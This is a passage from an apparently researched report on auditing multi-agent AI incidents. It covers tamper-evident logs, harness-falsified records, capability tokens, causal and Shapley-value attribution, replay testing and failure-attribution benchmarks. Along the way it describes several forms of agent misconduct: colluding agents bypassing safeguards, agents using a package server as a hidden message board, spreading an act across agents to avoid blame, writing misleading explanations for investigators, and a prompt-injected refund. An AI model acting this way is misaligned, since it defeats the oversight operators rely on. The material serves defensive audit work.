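Here n is the entry number and xₙ is the number of names. A real system would use a function such as SHA-256, which computes the code from the whole entry and has 2²⁵⁶ possible codes instead of 100.

| Entry | Event | Names | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records agent saves a list | 40 | 0 + 1 + 40 = 41 | 41 |
| 2 | Reminder agent adds to it | 12 | 287 + 2 + 12 = 301 | 01 |
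| 3 | Website agent reads it | 52 | 7 + 3 + 52 = 62 | 62 |
| 4 | Website agent publishes it | 52 | 434 + 4 + 52 = 490 | 90 |

After the fourth entry, the system publishes "entry 4, code 90" in a public log that accepts additions but no changes. This is a commitment, which fixes what the record must contain without revealing anything about the patients.

Suppose someone changes entry 2 so that the reminder agent appears to have added no names. The code should now be 89, but the log still has 01, so the hash chain exposes the change. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the later codes. The chain would then be consistent again, but it would end in 02 instead of the published code, 90.

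If entry 3 is missing, the numbers jump from 2 to 4, and the size of the gap shows how many entries are gone. The chain also fails, because entry 4's code would be 63 if it came straight after entry 2, and the recorded code is different.

A missing final entry is harder to detect. Entries 1 to 3 have consecutive numbers and correct codes, and nothing in them shows that a fourth existed. The published commitment exposes the loss only if the system published it before the entry disappeared.

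| Problem | Entry numbers expose it | Hash chain exposes it | Published code exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 2 altered | No | Yes | Not on its own |
| Entry 2 altered, later codes recalculated | No | No | Yes |
| Entry 3 missing | Yes | Yes | Not on its own |
| Entry 4 missing, after publication | No | No | Yes |
| Entry 4 missing, before publication | No | No | No |
| Event never numbered or recorded | No | No | No |

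Hash chains mainly protect a record's integrity, meaning that nobody has altered its entries. Completeness, meaning that no entry is missing, also requires numbering entries as they are captured, before a dishonest recorder can drop any. Even then, HANSARD detects a gap only when the next entry arrives, so the last moments before a system stops are the most exposed to undetected loss. OpenAI's restarts in July erased the latest part of a transcript. Publishing commitments more often would shorten the exposed period.

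### Records that are false from the start

None of these checks can show that an entry was true when the recorder wrote it. In coding agents, the harness that connects a model to its tools usually also writes the record of what happened. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to one harness and made it write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The records passed the hash chain's check in all 28 runs.

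Dai and colleagues also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that only the harness wrote the record in each one. No framework kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. They used a language model to classify the frameworks from their source code. A second model produced the same classification for fifteen of the sixteen and gave the other partial credit.

A record can be incomplete without anyone being dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, rejects some of the model's replies, such as those that request several tool calls at once, and records neither the replies nor the rejections. This happened in 19 of the 28 runs in one set, and the saved records looked complete.

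Dai and colleagues propose a second record, which they call a ledger, kept where the harness cannot change it. One part of the ledger logs everything that passes between the harness and the model, and another logs the processes that start and the files that change. Software then checks the harness's own record against the ledger for events that were left out and for entries with no match in the ledger, which count as inventions or changes.

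The comparison rules were fixed before a test on 84 new runs. The software detected 64 of 66 alterations (97%, with a 95% interval of about 90–99%). It did not wrongly report an invention or change in any of the 84 unaltered records, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%. It reported omissions in 15 of those records, correctly, because SWE-agent had dropped the tool calls.

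Readers without a ledger did much worse on an earlier set of 115 records. The best AI reader flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another AI reader flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, judging by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass both in its own record and in what it sent the model, so the ledger of model traffic also contained the false result. But the process that ran the software test had ended with a failure code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where the test had failed. An investigator therefore needs a record of what the agents did as well as what the model read and wrote.

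An operator who controls the ledger could still rewrite it. The ledger can also be checked against the model provider's copies, which matched it exactly for all 708 model calls in the main test. This check works only if the provider and the operator are separate companies, which they were not in the July intrusion.

These results support HANSARD's central idea of recording from outside the agents, but the experiments did not test its records of messages or delegation within a group of agents. The tasks also lasted at most seven minutes and came from one operator.

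### What signatures and explanations prove

A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this message, but not who that was. The same was true of the agents' signed messages in July. If the reminder agent keeps its key in a folder that the records agent can read, either agent could have signed the message. A stranger who hijacks the reminder agent doesn't need the key, because the agent will sign the stranger's request.

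*AGENTCAP* (2026) treats the key and the agent's identity separately. It gives an agent a signed token that specifies the agent, action, resource, expiry time and number of calls allowed. The signature shows that the token is genuine. A gateway then checks that the agent presenting the token is the one it was issued to, so this check is only as reliable as the gateway's method of recognising agents.

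An agent can pass on its permission under strict conditions. If b is the number of calls allowed, e the expiry time and d the number of further handovers allowed, the new token must satisfy:

b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d

The action and resource must stay the same. A token with d = 3 can therefore start a chain of at most three handovers, and no agent in the chain can have more authority than the one before it. Each new token identifies its parent, so an investigator could see how the website agent got permission to publish. CapChain, a 2026 proposal by Choong and colleagues, combines such tokens with a verifiable record of provenance.

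Even a reliable record can't fully verify an agent's explanation of its own actions. Suppose the website agent writes, "I published the list because the manager approved it." The record can prove that the agent's model produced this sentence, and it can show whether an approval ever reached the agent. If no approval did, the explanation is false. Otherwise it is plausible, but the agent might have published the list even without the approval.

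Models' stated reasons are unreliable, and an agent that expects an investigation could also deliberately write innocent-sounding ones. HANSARD therefore stores explanations but does not use them to establish causal links in the graph. An explanation can still suggest what to test, and it may show that the agent had certain information, which matters when deciding whether it participated knowingly.

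### Other proposals and their results

Nian, Yuan and colleagues argue in *Auditable Agents* (2026) that an investigator needs to establish what happened, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. One missing field in the log can make this impossible. For example, if an agent needs approval to send email but the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that researchers replayed existing agent logs through a rule checker and found that the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps.

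Nian and colleagues also report results for Aegis, a layer that checks tool calls before they run and writes signed, hash-chained records. It delayed calls by a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of them by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. This is negligible because a model usually takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a selected set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. However, it records the agent that made a call more reliably than the chain of agents that led to it, and an investigator needs the whole chain after a joint bypass.

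They rank records by how well they resist tampering, from unprotected records, through append-only and hash-chained ones, to signed ones. They say signatures let an outsider verify a record without relying on the original system. Dai and colleagues' experiment suggests that this overstates what signatures can do when the system that writes the record also holds the key. An outsider can confirm that the system signed the entry but still has to rely on the system for an accurate account of what happened.

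Some evidence can survive even when the logs do not. Nian and colleagues describe a method that adds a faint statistical pattern to each agent's choice of words. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of the tokens in a combined text to the right agent. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, it scored 22–24% on a different measure, while the alternatives scored at most about 4%. The operator has to set up the method beforehand, and it shows which agent wrote a text but not which agent acted on it.

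Li and colleagues' Agent-BOM is closer to HANSARD because it also builds a graph. One layer of the graph contains the models, tools and memory the agents can use, and the other contains what happened during a run, including the agents' goals, reasoning, decisions and actions. An audit starts from something suspicious, traces it back to its source and then follows its effects forward.

Unlike HANSARD, Agent-BOM has a working version, a plugin for the agent platform OpenClaw. In one test, a planner gave tasks to two other agents, and an attacker altered the goal in a message to one of them. The audit compared the planner's original goal with the message that arrived, found the difference and traced the altered task to the next agent. Investigators need to find this sort of path after a joint bypass.

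But Li and colleagues ran their tests on four attack scenarios that they reproduced themselves, and they give no rates for missed attacks or false alarms. They acknowledge that the graph will be incomplete if the platform doesn't record enough. Agent-BOM also uses an agent's reasoning to link what the agent read to what it did. This makes the graph easier to follow than HANSARD's, but the agent's explanation could mislead the investigator.

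Sardianos and colleagues criticise *Auditable Agents*, Agent-BOM and CapChain for assuming that the recorder is honest. The criticism is fair where the agents may have tampered with the record, but most operators will face simpler failures first. For those, a working system that records approvals and messages is more useful than an untested design that could also resist a dishonest recorder.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tamper-evident log for an earlier stage, recording how a company fine-tunes, deploys and monitors a model, and includes a small working example. Such a log could show which version of a model the agents ran on, but the paper does not settle how several organisations could write to one log at scale.

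### What agent protocols record

A shared protocol could help investigators connect records from different companies. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. In the version released on 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each request includes the name and version of the software that sent it, such as "my-app, version 1.0". Fifty agents running in the same application could all send the same name, so this information does little to tell them apart.

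The new version also removes sessions, whose identifiers could have helped an investigator group related requests. Tool providers can issue their own identifiers instead, but the protocol doesn't require them to. The new version deprecates MCP's built-in logging feature, which will keep working for at least twelve months.

More helpfully, the new version standardizes the names of the fields that carry a trace identifier, a label that travels with a request. According to Model Context Protocol, a single trace can now follow a tool call from the original application through the MCP server to the services it uses. If each company keeps the identifier, an investigator can match their logs. But matching identifiers don't prove who made the request or that the logs are complete.

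In March, the Model Context Protocol roadmap listed audit trails among the problems businesses were having, and its maintainers expected to address most such needs through optional extensions. The roadmap that followed the July release prioritizes agent identity, delegation and proof that a caller holds the key linked to its token, but not audit trails. These measures would make stolen tokens less useful and could make delegation easier to trace.

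Agents can also communicate directly through another protocol, A2A. Sardianos and colleagues report that A2A provides only an identifier for matching related messages, and that MCP has no audit feature. An operator that wants a reliable record therefore has to add one itself, and for now it cannot expect its partners' records to be compatible with its own.

### Gaps, costs and confidentiality

A witness can record only what passes through it. In the July intrusion, agents used a package server as a message board. HANSARD's tool-call witness would probably have recorded their posts, even though nobody had listed the server as a message channel, because an agent needs a tool to post anything. The witness would have been less useful once agents were running programs on somebody else's computer. It would also record a message hidden in ordinary text without detecting it, and there would be no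 gap in the record's numbering to raise suspicion.

Recording itself seems practical. A delay of 8.3 milliseconds for each of the 17,600 or so actions in Hugging Face's timeline would add about two and a half minutes over several days. In Dai and colleagues' main test, the ledger needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checked, but used 2.78 times as much in practice because they kept every rewritten version. HANSARD would record at more points and analyse the graph as it grew, and nobody has measured how much computing time and storage this would take.

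Privacy is a greater concern, because a full record of the clinic's agents would contain patients' names, staff emails and probably some passwords, making it an attractive target. HANSARD limits this risk by having each company publish only hashes and disclose the contents through legal process. The hashes can be combined in a tree, where each hash is calculated from the two below it, up to a single hash called the Merkle root. To prove that one entry belongs to a log of a million, a company would need to provide only about 20 other hashes.

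*SPICE-INTENT-CHAIN* (2026), a draft internet standard, divides the information in a similar way. A token lists everyone who has handled a request, because each recipient needs this list to decide whether to allow the request. The history of the request's content stays in a separate registry for auditors, and the token carries only that history's Merkle root.

Publishing only hashes doesn't remove every privacy risk. If an entry contains little more than a patient's name, an outsider could hash a list of likely names and look for a match, so the system should add a secret random value to each entry before hashing it. The company also has to decide how long to keep the contents. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for certain logs, which Sardianos and colleagues consider short because intrusions can go unnoticed for a long time and lawsuits are slow. They suggest keeping the hashes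 for years, which is cheap. But once the company has deleted the contents, a hash can only confirm that a copy kept by someone else is genuine.

Hashes also partly protect trade secrets, because a company can show that an entry is authentic without revealing its model or the rest of its log. An investigator still has to read the entry, which may include confidential instructions. If OpenAI had published commitments while its agents were running in July, the outside investigators could have checked that the transcripts they received were unaltered and that no recorded transcripts were missing. Readers of their report would still have had to trust the investigators about any non-public information that OpenAI removed.

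## Working out which agents caused the breach

Even with a complete record of what each agent did, the investigator still has to find out which actions the breach depended on. The usual starting point is the but-for test, which courts also use. Under this test, an action caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In the clinic, the list would have stayed private if any one of the reminder, records or website agents had been absent, so all three pass the test. The scheduling agent did nothing, so it fails.

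The but-for test fails when another agent would have done the same thing. Suppose the clinic also has a newsletter agent, which was due to send out the contents of the shared folder at 9:05 but skipped the task because the website agent had published them at 9:00. Without the website agent, the list would still have leaked five minutes later, so by the but-for test the website agent did not cause the leak. Such redundancy is common among AI agents because many run on the same model with the same access.

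### Backups and simultaneous acts

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a well-known example of the same problem. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have shattered even if Suzy hadn't thrown. We still want to call Suzy's throw the cause, not Billy's.

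Halpern's definition has three conditions:

1. The action and the harm both happened.
2. The harm would not have happened if the action had been different and certain other facts had stayed as they actually were.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous.

The investigator can choose which facts to hold fixed, but they must be facts about what actually happened. In the bottle example, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If that stays fixed and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. No fact can be held fixed to make Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock did hit. In the clinic example, the newsletter agent sent nothing. If that stays fixed and the website agent is removed, there is no leak, so the website agent is a cause and its backup is not.

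Suppose that both agents release the list at 9:00. In Halpern's version, lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to burn it down. Holding facts fixed no longer helps, because both events took place. The fire depends on the two events together, not on either alone, so the pair is the cause and each event is "part of a cause". The newsletter agent is therefore part of the cause if it released the list at the same time, but not if it was only ready to. The operator may still want to correct a backup that was ready to leak the list, even if it didn't help cause the breach.

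Under earlier versions of the definition, which Halpern developed with Judea Pearl, the investigator could also imagine that other people had acted differently. This made each of two simultaneous acts a cause, but it had odd results in other cases. If candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, B's supporters are not causes of A's victory. But they become causes if the ballot includes a third candidate who gets no votes, because the investigator can imagine eight of A's voters switching to that candidate, and a single supporter of B could then change the result. Under the 2015 definition, B's supporters are never causes. Any eight of A's voters together form a cause, since A would have lost if all eight had voted for B.

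Halpern's pollution example applies to safeguards that fail only under a large enough load. One company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause. If it takes 50, neither company is a cause on its own, but the two together are. If it takes 80, only the larger polluter is a cause, because the smaller one's 60 kilograms made no difference. Halpern notes that the law would typically treat the smaller polluter as a contributing cause as well.

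Whether each release is a cause by itself also depends on how the investigator describes the harm. If the question is only why the list leaked, two simultaneous releases are parts of one cause. If the investigator distinguishes a leak through the website, a leak through the newsletter and a leak through both, each release is a separate cause, because without it the list would have leaked differently. Halpern considers this dependence a feature of the definition. It gives investigators a reason to choose a description before looking at the results, since a different one could implicate or clear an agent.

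### Degrees of responsibility

Halpern's definition does not measure how close an agent came to being decisive. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a number for this. If N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on an action, the degree of responsibility of that action is:

1 / (N + 1)

Suppose a candidate wins an election 11 to 0. No single vote was decisive, but if five voters had switched sides, the count would have been 6 to 5 and each of the winner's remaining votes would have been decisive. N is therefore 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate had won 6 to 5, N would be 0 and each of the winner's voters would have a degree of 1. Suzy's degree is 1/2, because one change (Billy not throwing) would have made her throw decisive. Billy's is 0, because his throw was not a cause.

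These numbers are not shares, because they don't have to add up to 1. They total 11/6 in the 11–0 vote and 6 in the 6–5 vote. They can also be very small. If 700 agents each did enough alone to cause a breach, each would have a degree of 1/700, even though the breach certainly happened and they all took part. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out that the number also depends on which changes the investigator is willing to consider.

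Chockler and Halpern treat blame separately from responsibility because blame depends on what someone knew. In their example, one of ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Two agents with the same causal role can also differ in blame if one knew it was contributing to the breach and the other didn't.

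### Dividing the harm among the agents

Sardianos and colleagues measure effects in a way that an investigator can, in principle, test by experiment. For any set of agents S, the effect is the drop in the probability of harm when those agents are absent:

v(S) = P(harm) − P(harm without the agents in S)

When one agent is removed, the others can still react. If the newsletter agent would have released the list in 60% of the cases where the website agent did not, removing the website agent prevents the leak in only 40% of cases, so the website agent's effect is 0.4.

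Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, define the causal contribution of a person or company as the same kind of difference. They call it a theoretical anchor because nobody can observe it directly. They also let the investigator neutralise a party's decisions instead of removing the party, which can change the answer. Without the records agent, there would be no list to leak. But if the investigator replaces it with a more careful agent that checks who can open the folder and saves the list elsewhere, the comparison shows that the fault lay in how the original agent did its job.

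The Shapley value divides v(all), the effect of removing every agent, among the individual agents. Imagine removing the agents one at a time, in a random order, and crediting each one with the amount that v rises when it goes. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For n agents, the value for agent i is the sum, over every set S that does not contain i, of:

[|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

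Here |S| is the number of agents in S, and the factor in front is the probability that exactly the agents in S have gone before i.

Sardianos and colleagues combine this with a second number, the synergy residual, which compares the effect of removing everyone with the effects of removing the agents one at a time:

ρ = (v(all) − sum of the single-agent effects) / v(all)

Three small cases show how these measures behave. Each has three agents, and the breach is certain if all three take part. In the last column, a "finder" obtains a password and two "users" both use it, although one user would have been enough.

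| Measure | Any one agent is enough | The breach needs all three | The breach needs the finder and at least one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing one agent | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | Finder 1, users 0 and 0 |
| Causes under Halpern's definition | The three together | Each agent | The finder; the two users together |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/3 each | 1 each | Finder 1, users 1/2 each |
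| Shapley value | 1/3 each | 1/3 each | Finder 2/3, users 1/6 each |
| Synergy residual | 1 | −2 | 0 |

If any one of the three agents is enough to cause the breach, removing them one at a time prevents it only when the last agent is removed, and each agent is last in a third of the orders. If the breach needs all three, removing the first agent prevents it, and each agent is first in a third of the orders. Each agent's Shapley value is therefore 1/3 in both cases. The residual, however, is (1 − 0)/1 = 1 when any one agent is enough and (1 − 3)/1 = −2 when all three are needed.

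A finder and two users can be removed in six orders. In four of them, removing the finder prevents the breach. In the other two, both users are removed before the finder, and removing the second user prevents it. The Shapley values are therefore 4/6 for the finder and 1/6 for each user. The residual is (1 − 1)/1 = 0, the same as if the finder had acted alone and the users had been bystanders. Sardianos and colleagues show that the residual, multiplied by v(all), equals the sum of the differences between each agent's Shapley value and its single-agent effect. Here the differences are −1/3 for the finder and +1/6 for each user, which sum to 0.

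This is a serious weakness, because the residual is supposed to expose what Sardianos and colleagues call attribution laundering, in which an adversary avoids blame falling on any one agent by spreading an act over interchangeable agents until none of them passes the but-for test. The residual is 1 when the agents are fully redundant, which reveals the evasion, but it can be 0 when one step is indispensable, however many agents share the remaining work. With one finder and 699 users, it is still 0, the finder's Shapley value is 699/700, and each user's is about two in a million. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied the residual on mixed structures like this. An investigator can guard against the problem by removing pairs and larger groups of agents that did similar work.

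HANSARD would also check for interchangeable agents while a system is running, and raise a warning if a dangerous action was about to happen and no single agent was essential to it. However, Sardianos and colleagues expect false alarms from systems with harmless backups, which engineers build in for reliability.

The Shapley value is hard to calculate for large groups because the number of possible sets doubles with each added agent. Three agents form eight sets, 20 form about a million, and for 700 the number of sets has 211 digits. Investigators would have to sample the orders in which agents could join the group, or treat similar agents as one. *Agents that Matter* (2026) compares several ways of doing such calculations, including the Owen value, which takes account of groups fixed in advance, and the Myerson value, which takes account of which agents can communicate with each other.

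Grouping can change the result considerably. Suppose one operator runs two of three interchangeable agents and another operator runs the third. The Shapley value assigns 2/3 of the harm to the operator with two agents. The Owen value, with the agents grouped by operator, assigns 1/2 to each operator. The Shapley value therefore increases an operator's share when it adds redundant agents, while the Owen value does not, and there is no mathematical way to decide which is fairer.

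### What an agent could have done instead

Instead of imagining an agent removed, Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, consider what would have happened if the agents had done their best to prevent the harm. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. Braking would have left the first car with a 20% chance of failing to stop and the second with a 60% chance.

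Mu and Najib take a set of agents, keep their actual behaviour, and assume that everyone else tries to avoid the crash. If neither car brakes, the probability of a crash is 1. If the first car carries on and the second brakes, it is 0.6. If the second carries on and the first brakes, it is 0.2. If both brake, it is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so that much of the risk was unavoidable. The Shapley value then divides the remaining 0.88:

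First car: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

Second car: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The first car bears more responsibility because it had better brakes and could have done more to prevent the crash. Assigning responsibility by removing each car in turn would instead give each half, because there is no crash if either car is absent.

Mu and Najib prove that the shares their method assigns add up to the avoidable part of the harm, that agents with identical contributions get equal shares, and that an agent that makes no difference gets nothing. The method needs a full description of the situation, including every available action and its probability of success. That is realistic for two cars at a junction but not for language-model agents, which can write any program or message. The principle still applies to a joint bypass, where an agent that could have raised an alarm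 differs from one that could only have stayed out. The method measures what the agents could have achieved, whether or not they were trying to prevent harm.

### Testing causes by replay

To measure v(S) for a real breach, an investigator would need to rerun the same events without some of the agents, a method researchers call replay. HANSARD would store the model versions, random seed, sampling settings and every tool response for this purpose. The investigator first reruns the episode unchanged to see whether the breach recurs. They then silence one agent, let the others react, and repeat this enough times to estimate how often the breach still happens.

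Investigators can also use replay to carry out Halpern's test. If a backup steps in when the website agent is silenced, the investigator reruns the episode with the website agent silent and the backup kept inactive, as it was in the original episode. If the leak disappears, the website agent caused it. Sardianos and colleagues report how many agents the investigator had to hold to their original behavior, which they call the compensation-set size. They prefer it to the degree of responsibility because Chockler and Halpern's formula counts changes to what other agents actually did, and the 2015 definition doesn't allow such changes. If the search finds nothing, the investigator should report "no cause found" up to a stated number of agents, and never "innocent". Keeping backups inactive doesn't help when agents act simultaneously, because the investigator then has to remove several agents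 together.

A model's output varies between runs, so every result has a sampling error. Suppose the leak occurs in every unchanged replay, and silencing the reminder agent prevents it in 14 of 20 replays. The estimated effect is 0.7, with a 95% Wilson interval of 0.48 to 0.85. With 140 of 200 replays, the estimate is the same but the interval narrows to 0.63 to 0.76. If the breach was partly due to chance and recurs in only a tenth of unchanged replays, no agent can have an effect larger than 0.1, and the investigator needs far more runs to detect it.

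Testing many agents also produces false positives. If 700 agents had no effect and the investigator calculated a 95% interval for each, about 17 would appear to have contributed by chance. Sardianos and colleagues would therefore require the lower end of the interval to exceed a threshold declared with the finding. Running 100 replays for each of 700 agents would also mean rerunning the episode 70,000 times, and the episode may have lasted several days. An investigation of that size would probably have to rerun short sections of the episode or remove whole groups of agents at once.

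### Causal Agent Replay

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) offers working software for a simpler version of the problem, finding the decisive step in one agent's run. In the main example, a customer-support agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. It looks up the order, decides to issue the refund, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The tool call moves the money, but the agent made the decision in the step before.

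The software goes back to a chosen step, lets the same model choose again, and runs all the later steps many times. If the bad outcome becomes less common, the step mattered. But a new choice at an early step also causes the model to make all its later choices again, so a harmless early step can appear important. Shah's solution is the "point of commitment", the latest step at which choosing again still makes a measurable difference.

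Shah tested the method on artificial models with known causes. In one, the middle step of three was decisive, and the method identified it. In another, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. The software estimated Shapley values of 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and almost zero for an irrelevant third step. The estimates were close to the exact value of 0.455 for each of the two steps, which is half the exact total of 0.91.

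The second test also shows a limit of the point of commitment. The total of 0.91 implies that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when the model chooses again. Redoing the first step also redoes the second, which lowers the chance of a bad outcome by 0.91. Redoing only the second lowers it by 0.7. Both effects are large, so the rule selects the second step because it came later, although the outcome depended equally on both. In a joint bypass, the same rule would select the last indispensable agent over those whose earlier actions made the bypass possible. The Shapley estimate avoids this, and Shah recommends it when steps interact.

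These results show that the calculations work when the answer is known, but Shah did not test them on a real incident or on several agents acting together. The demonstrations used simulated tools, and the method does not cover tools with real side effects.

*CausalFlow* (2026) instead replaces a step with a corrected version, and counts the step as responsible if at least one of several proposed corrections rescues the run. This is useful for finding repairs, but it can blame the wrong step. If each correction had a 10% chance of rescuing the run by luck, ten attempts would implicate the step about 65% of the time. Correcting a later step might also repair an earlier agent's mistake, even though the later step didn't cause it.

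### When a replay is not valid

A replay is evidence about the original events only if it reproduces them faithfully. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested whether restoring an exact copy of a saved state is enough to ensure this. They saved a simulated task at 24 points and restored the copies. A fixed program, rather than an AI model, continued from each copy, so any difference between runs had to come from the simulation, in which tools sometimes failed at random.

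The copies had the same hashes as the originals, but the restored runs did not always continue the same way. When tools failed 5% of the time, the restored run differed from the original in 9 of 24 cases, and at a 20% failure rate it differed in 20 of 24. The saved state left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that position too, all 24 matched.

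Five copies of the same saved state always matched one another, even when they all differed from the original run. Comparing the replays only with each other would have missed this difference, and so would comparing outcomes, because the final score was the same in every run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend measuring how often an unedited replay matches the original run before drawing any conclusion from an edited one. None of the replay methods they reviewed has a reported match rate. Shah's software can calculate how often actions match, but the paper gives no figure.

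An exact replay may be impossible when the model runs on a provider's servers. Shah explains that the same request can produce different answers even at the setting meant to remove randomness, because the servers process requests in batches of varying size, which slightly changes the arithmetic. An investigator can still compare how often each outcome occurs across many runs. The problem is worse if the provider has updated or withdrawn the version that the agents used, because the replay then measures the behaviour of a different model. Sardianos and colleagues think that the investigator should make no causal claim in that case, and they describe establishing when replay is valid as the largest single gap in their design. In the July intrusion, most of the agents ran on an unreleased model, so only OpenAI could have arranged a valid replay.

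Replay can also fail because the record lacks a response that an agent needs. HANSARD would answer the agents' tool calls with stored responses instead of touching real systems, which works while the agents repeat what they did before. But an agent that compensates for a missing one may open a file or contact a server that no agent used in the original run, and the record then contains no response. Replay is therefore least reliable when agents can fill in for one another, unless the investigator can rebuild the systems they attacked.

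Finally, the investigator has to be clear about what they removed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish between changing what an agent reads and changing the world it acts in. Suppose the reminder agent sent a message and also edited a shared file. Deleting the message from the other agents' contexts tests the effect of the message alone, because the edited file is still there. To measure the effect of everything the reminder agent did, the investigator has to start the replay before it acted.

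### How well AI can name the agent and the step

Because replay uses a lot of resources, many researchers ask an AI model to read the record of a failed run and name the agent and step at fault. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, the first widely used benchmark for this. It contains 184 failed runs by automatically generated and hand-crafted teams of agents. The original methods named the right step in 25.5% of the runs by automatically generated teams and 8.8% of those by hand-crafted teams, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026).

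Results have since improved a great deal. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) use one AI agent to turn the record into a graph of how earlier work influenced later work. A second agent starts from a suspicious point in the graph and traces the error back, checking each link against the original record. The paper compares this method with CHIEF, an earlier graph-building method, and with a single reading of the raw record.

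| Method | Generated teams: step | Generated teams: agent | Hand-crafted teams: step | Hand-crafted teams: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw record, read by Claude Opus 5 | 46.4% | 67.2% | 22.4% | 50.0% |
| CHIEF with DeepSeek V3.2 | 45.6% | 68.8% | 29.3% | 72.4% |
| Influence graph with Claude Opus 5 | 55.2% | 71.2% | 29.3% | 63.8% |

The best methods now identify the right agent in a little over 70% of runs, but on the hand-crafted teams they still miss the step in about seven runs out of ten. The samples are small. With 125 runs, the 95% interval around 55.2% extends from 46% to 64%, so the 3.6-point lead over the previous best method could be chance. Accuracy also depends on the model, and a newer model can do worse. When Bakish and colleagues ran CHIEF with the newer Opus 5, it identified the right agent on the hand-crafted teams in 51.7% of runs, about 20 points lower than with DeepSeek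 V3.2.

Newer benchmarks are larger because researchers create the failures deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) describes how Who&When Pro inserts one error into a successful run and keeps the run only if it then fails, which produced 12,326 examples. This makes the labels more reliable, but every labelled error passes the but-for test, so the benchmark contains no cases where another agent would have caused the same failure anyway. Those cases are the main difficulty in a joint bypass.

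Inserting errors can also leave clues. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs from one of the systems in Who&When Pro. A simple word-counting classifier found the inserted error in all 311, even though it looked at each step in isolation. In all but one of these runs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the error. Without special training for the task, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 scored between 56% and 59%.

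Models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's labels scored at least 99.7%. Adding plausible reasoning after the error lowered those models' scores by 31 to 99 points, but lowered the scores of models without special training by at most 9. The trained models had learned to find where the reasoning stopped rather than where the error was. An investigator who chose a tool by its score on this benchmark would pick the tool most likely to fail in a real incident.

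Xu and Gao found a different problem in Aegis, a benchmark unrelated to the tool-call checker of the same name. The task is to identify the faulty agents in a group, and there can be more than one, so it is closer to a joint bypass. With partial credit, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%, and blaming every agent scored 49.2%. GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of cases, compared with 1.5% for blaming everyone. The exact score is the relevant one for an investigator, because partial credit hides how many innocent agents a method accuses.

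These benchmarks mostly cover unintentional failures and artificial errors. *Aegis* (2025) comes closest to an attack, since it plants instructions in what an agent reads or replaces the agent's output with a faulty one. The result resembles a hijacked agent, but the agent does not try to hide its part afterwards. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes two benchmarks that include hostile agents. TAMAS has 300 adversarial cases, some with colluding agents, and BAD-ACTS has a compromised agent that manipulates others into harmful actions. Both measure how well a system resists an attack, not whether anyone can later identify the attackers. There is therefore little evidence on how accurately AI readers would identify agents that deliberately mislead them, and the figures above probably overstate that accuracy.

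Even honest failures may not have a single correct answer. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have several acceptable ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends using automated readers to rank the likely steps and find similar incidents, while a person makes and signs the final attribution. It also warns that combining several automated readers does not make the result reliable. This advice is sensible for a joint bypass, where an investigator could use the ranking to decide which agents to remove first in a replay.

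### Agents that do not participate honestly

Schroeder de Witt objected that credit assignment assumes shared goals, a known score and honest participation. The causal tests above do not need the first two. The investigator defines the harm, such as the list becoming public, so they do not have to know what the agents were trying to achieve. The Shapley formula needs only the value of v for each set of agents, whether those agents were partners, rivals or strangers.

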